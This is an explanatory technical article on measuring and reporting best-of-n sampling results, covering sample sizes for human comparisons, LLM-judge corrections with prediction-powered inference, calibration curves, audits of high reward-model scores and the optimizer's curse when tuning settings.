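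Small improvements require a lot of ratings. Suppose people would prefer the selected answer in 55% of all possible comparisons. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when the true rate is 50%. The required number of independent comparisons is

(1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

The number falls quickly as the true win rate rises:

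| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 50 |

In practice, comparisons are independent when each one uses a different prompt. Ten people rating the same pair of answers provide less information than ten people rating different pairs.

Careless raters greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. If the selected answer is truly better on 60% of prompts but raters recognise the better answer only 75% of the time, the win rate they report is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55%, and the required number of comparisons rises from 190 to 780. With raters who are right 90% of the time, it would be about 300. Taking the majority vote of three of the 75% raters would reduce the number of prompts to about 410 but require more than 1,200 ratings. Unless prompts are scarce, it is better to collect a single rating on each of 780 prompts, which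 takes fewer ratings.

Many evaluations are smaller. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, seven people compared four methods on 120 prompts. One method won 65% of the prompts and no other won more than 17%, so 120 prompts were more than enough to show which was best. If two methods were closer in quality, a comparison on 120 prompts would reliably detect a difference only if the better method's true win rate were about 63% or more.

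### Why teams fall back on automatic evaluators

At ten minutes each, 780 comparisons take 130 hours. Testing four values of n takes 520 hours, and a new reward model requires repeating all the comparisons. Experts cost more and are harder to find, and the graders for *QEDBENCH* spent over 1,000 hours in total. The WebGPT researchers also relied on a validation reward model for many experiments because of cost.

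Automatic graders can be about as accurate as people on average. In Dekoninck and colleagues' collection of proofs, GPT-5 judged correctness with 90.8% accuracy, on a par with their human judges. Such a grader is an attractive replacement for human raters if it doesn't share the selector's errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces an automatic grader for proofs, built because expert grading took too much time and money, but uses human experts for all of its main results.

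Another way to reduce the number of human ratings needed is to predict them before generating the answers. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use a few hundred outputs, each rated by several people, to estimate how closely a scorer follows human ratings and whether the benefit tapers off at high scores. They then forecast the gain from selecting more strongly. The forecasts beat simpler ones on held-out outputs, but the tests stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10. Best-of-2 already reaches 0.19, so the method has not yet been shown to replace human ratings at the values of n that people use.

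## How should a best-of-n result be measured and reported?

A best-of-n report should give the selected answer's improvement over an unselected answer to the same prompt, as measured by an evaluator that was not used to select the answer. A few hundred human ratings of selected answers can then correct the result for errors that the evaluator shares with the selector.

### One evaluation from start to finish

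Suppose a software company wants to know whether best-of-16 improves its support assistant. The selector is a reward model trained on ratings by the company's staff. The evaluator is a language-model judge from a different family, and people will check some of its verdicts.

Before generating any answers, the team writes down the selector and its input format, the value of n, the rule for ties and the judge's instructions. It also sets aside 2,000 customer questions that it did not use to train the reward model. Any detail left open until the results are in gives the team a chance to pick the version that happens to look best. The evaluation then has four steps:

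1. The assistant independently writes 64 answers to each question.
2. The reward model scores all 64, and the highest-scoring of the first 16 becomes the selected answer.
3. The team draws one of the other 48 at random, to represent what a customer would get without best-of-n.
4. The judge sees the two answers in random order, without their scores, and picks the better one.

Suppose the judge prefers the selected answer on 66% of 2,000 prompts. The standard error is √(0.66 · 0.34 / 2,000), or 1.1 percentage points. The sample size is the number of prompts, even though the assistant wrote 128,000 answers. Shah and Li stress that answers in the same pool are not independent repetitions of the experiment. If a team draws several pools for one prompt, it should average their results first and count the prompt once.

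If the judge gives grades instead of picking a winner, the team subtracts the random answer's grade from the selected answer's grade on each question and averages the differences. Pairing the answers cancels out the difficulty of the question. Suppose grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the grades of two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.7. With 2,000 questions, the average gain has a standard error of 0.35 points, compared with 0.63 if the selected and random answers came from two separate sets of 2,000 questions.

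### Results for other values of n

The team drew 64 answers per question because one such pool gives an estimate for every n up to 64. Sort the M answers in a pool from the lowest selector score to the highest, and imagine picking n of them at random. The answer at rank i wins if it is among the n and the other n − 1 all rank below it. The probability of this is

wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each answer's grade by its weight wᵢ and adding up the results gives the expected grade under best-of-n. The ranks come from the selector and the grades from the evaluator. Here is a pool of five:

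| Selector's rank | Evaluator's grade | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 72 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 (highest) | 64 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Expected grade | | 60.2 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 |

In this pool the expected grade peaks at n = 4, because the answer the selector scores highest is not the best one. A single pool is weak evidence, so the team averages the estimates over all 2,000 questions. They split the weights equally among tied answers, as in Holdout Best-of-N.

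*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the expected highest score when the same score both ranks the answers and grades them. The argument also works with a separate evaluator, because the weights depend only on rank. The binomial coefficients become enormous in large pools, so the paper computes each weight as a product of ratios:

wᵢ = n / (M − n + 1) · ∏ (i − j) / (M − j + 1), with j running from 1 to n − 1

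Grading all 128,000 answers would be expensive, but many of them have little effect on the estimate. At n = 16, the top 20 answers of 64 carry about 99.9% of the weight. The estimate becomes noisier as n approaches M, because the top answer's weight is n/M, and at n = 64 the estimate uses only that answer. Estimates for neighbouring values of n use nearly the same answers, so a smooth curve does not show that the estimates are precise.

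### Correcting the judge with human ratings

The judge may share some of the reward model's errors, so the team picks 400 of the 2,000 questions at random and has people compare the same pairs of answers. People prefer the selected answer on 58% of these questions. The judge prefers it on 65% of the same questions, seven points more. Subtracting this excess from the judge's result on all 2,000 questions gives the corrected estimate:

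66% − (65% − 58%) = 59%

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the corrected estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates. The estimate is unbiased relative to human preference, so any error that the raters share with the selector stays in the result.

The standard error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If p is the judge's win rate, h the human win rate, D the share of questions on which they disagree, N the number of questions the judge sees and m the number that people rate, the paper's formula for the variance becomes

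p(1 − p)/N + (D − (p − h)²)/m

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that a language model agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time, so 32% is a realistic value for D. At that value, the standard error is 3.0 points. The formula assumes that the two sets of questions are separate, but they overlap in this example, which lowers the standard error to 2.7 points.

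The 400 human ratings alone would give 58% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so here the full correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Writing the estimate in another way shows why:

58% + w · (66% − 65%), with w = 1 for the full correction

The judge's only contribution is evidence that the 400 questions were slightly less favourable to best-of-n than the full set. If the judge often disagrees with people, this evidence is weak and deserves a smaller weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which tunes the weight. In this example the standard errors would be:

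| Judge and people disagree on | Full correction | Best weight | Human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of questions | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 32% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

At 10% disagreement, the judge makes 400 human ratings about as informative as 800. At 32% disagreement, it adds almost nothing, and the best weight, about 0.35, gives an estimate just above 58%.

The uncorrected 66% has a much smaller standard error, but that error only measures how much the judge's result would vary with a different set of questions. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions of an experiment, and none of the intervals contained the true value.

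### Why people should rate the selected answers

If the team had instead asked people to compare pairs of random answers, people and the judge would each have preferred the first answer 50% of the time on average, because neither answer has an advantage. The team would have measured an excess of zero and kept reporting 66%. The judge's errors raise the win rate only when the selector favours answers that the judge also overrates.

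Ratings of random answers become usable if each one counts in proportion to its chance of being selected. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, developed such a method for companies that have one rated answer per prompt, for example from customer feedback. Each rated answer gets roughly the weight n · uⁿ⁻¹ from the earlier quantile formula, where u is the fraction of answers to the same prompt that score lower. Their estimate adds up two parts:

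- the average quality that an automatic evaluator predicts for the selected answers
- the average, over the rated answers, of the weight times the difference between actual and predicted quality

In one simulation, the evaluator's predictions alone differed from the true value by 0.049 at n = 8 and by 0.369 at n = 256. Adding the second part reduced the bias to at most 0.003 but made the estimate less precise. Its 95% confidence interval widened from 0.052 at n = 8 to 0.455 at n = 256.

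Most random answers would rarely be selected, so their ratings provide little information about the answers that are. A standard approximation for weighted samples suggests that 400 rated random answers are as informative as about 48 rated selected answers at n = 16, and only three at n = 256. The method is useful when the ratings already exist, but a team paying for new ratings should spend the money on selected answers.

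### Calibration curves

A calibration curve predicts the human rating of an answer from its automatic score. The team fits the curve on a set of rated answers and applies it to the rest. They can use one set of rated random answers for every n and every selector, while the correction above needs new ratings for each.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this approach on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, using GPT-5 in place of the human raters. With labels for 5% of the data, the curves ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. But for a deliberately unhelpful system, the prediction was 0.31 too high on average, a large error in a study concerned with differences as small as 0.02. The prompts were the same, but this system's answers were worse than other systems' answers with the same judge score.

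Best-of-n also changes the answers but not the prompts. The part of the curve that matters most depends on the few random answers with high scores. Of 400 random answers, about 17 score above the typical winner at n = 16, and about one does at n = 256.

Even with unlimited ratings, a curve based on the evaluator's score can be wrong for selected answers. In the earlier example, the held-out reward model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the selector's. At n = 16, the held-out model shows a gain of 1.87, but the true gain is 1.25. Half of the variance in the held-out scores is error, so a curve fitted on random answers halves each score's distance from the average and predicts a gain of 0.94. This is an underestimate because the curve omits the selector's score, which is separate evidence that these answers are good.

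Fitting the curve to the selector's score avoids that problem, provided the answers to a prompt are independent draws. The curve still has to allow for differences between prompts, and high scores are still rare. A curve can also take several inputs. Landesberg and Narayan included answer length, which improved their rankings.

They recommend checking the curve on a small labelled sample from each new system. If the labels clearly differ from the predictions on average, the team should refit the curve or stop quoting an absolute figure. It can also add the average difference to the prediction, which applies the same human correction to a better-calibrated judge. The check needs enough labels to detect a difference. In the support-assistant example, 100 ratings would give a standard error of 5.6 points on the judge's seven-point excess, so the team could easily miss the excess.

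### Auditing the highest scores

Where answers can be marked right or wrong, a team can test directly whether the highest-scoring ones are good. Gui and colleagues did this in the earlier comparison of the top four of 32 answers with the whole pool. If the top four are worse on average than the pool, the reward model is misleading at the high scores that matter for best-of-n.

Gui and colleagues split the prompts into two halves to avoid choosing n and testing it on the same data. When the top four did worse in one half, they picked the n between 1 and 32 that worked best there and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Across their 65 combinations of reward model and task, limiting n this way raised the success rate by 0.85 percentage points on average. In the six programming combinations where the top four did worse, the success rate rose by 9.2 points.

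Ranking accuracy, an ordinary accuracy test, was almost as good as the audit at identifying where a limit would help. Given one case where a limit clearly helped and one where it did not, the audit rated the first as riskier 98.3% of the time and ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, a difference well within chance. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no marked answers, did so only 35.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The audit's advantage is that it shows which values of n are at risk.

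The audit can also expose a mistake in how a team uses the reward model. On one set of mathematics problems, the Tulu reward model's choices improved up to n = 64 when it was given the question and answer in the usual chat format. When it was given only the answer, formatted as a user's message, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six points lower by n = 256. Accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers hid the question but kept the chat format, so the missing question cannot fully explain the drop.

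A good result applies only to values of n up to the size of the pool. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out a decline at larger n, so the support team's 64 answers per question cannot justify using best-of-256.

### Choosing the settings on the same data

If the team tries several values of n, reward models or prompts and reports the best result, it is selecting a second time. This is the optimizer's curse again, with settings as the options, and it inflates the reported figure even if the evaluator is unbiased.

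In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* with 500 test items and equally good options, the best option's score was 1.5 percentage points too high when a system had 3 options and 4.0 points too high when it had 50. A system with 50 options beat an equally good system with 3 options 94% of the time.

The inflation follows the same k(n) as best-of-n, where n is now the number of options. In this simulation, each option's score has a chance error of about 1.9 points, excluding item difficulty, which affects all options equally. Multiplying that error by k(3) = 0.85 and k(50) = 2.25 gives an inflation of 1.6 points for 3 options and 4.3 points for 50, close to the simulated values.

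In the paper's experiments with real language models on mathematics and law questions, the best option scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Some of that gap is not inflation, because the reference gives weight to every option on the shortlist, not just the best one.

The simplest remedy is to choose the settings on one set of questions and report results on another. The paper proposes a version that makes fuller use of the data. It fixes the shortlist, repeatedly splits the questions in two, weights the options by their scores on one part and grades them on the other. In the simulation, the average over the splits was never off by more than about 0.3 points. This average estimates the value of the whole selection procedure, which can differ from the value of the one option a team finally uses.

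Schweisthal and colleagues suggest a cautious rule for choosing n. They estimate each candidate n's improvement over a single answer and compute lower confidence bounds that hold for all candidates at once. They then choose the n with the highest lower bound, or keep a single answer if no bound is above zero. In tests on school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, this rule led to a harmful n less often than picking the highest estimate.

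Testing on separate questions removes the effect of luck but not the judge's consistent biases. If the support team tests ten reward models and keeps the one whose choices the judge scores highest, it will tend to keep one that shares the judge's errors. Because the judge's scores were used to select that reward model, the judge will overrate its choices on new questions too. The final comparison therefore needs human ratings collected after the team has settled on a reward model.

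### When to report the selector's own score

The selector's score is still useful for checking that the system works. The selected answers must score at least as high as the average of their pool, so a lower score means a bug, such as a reversed sign. If the score hardly rises with n, the answers may be nearly identical or the scorer may be producing many ties.

It also helps to plot the selector's score beside the evaluator's result for each n. When Schweisthal and colleagues did this for three language models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, the selector's score kept rising with n while accuracy peaked and then fell. A widening gap doesn't prove that the answers are getting worse, since the normal model predicts one even when they are improving, but the team can use it to decide where to collect human ratings.

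The report should plot both curves in the same unit and give the selector's curve a label such as "reward-model score" rather than "quality". For the support assistant, the reward model's scores might predict an 84% win rate at n = 16. The report could show that beside the judge's 66% and the corrected 59%, with the number of questions and the standard error for each.
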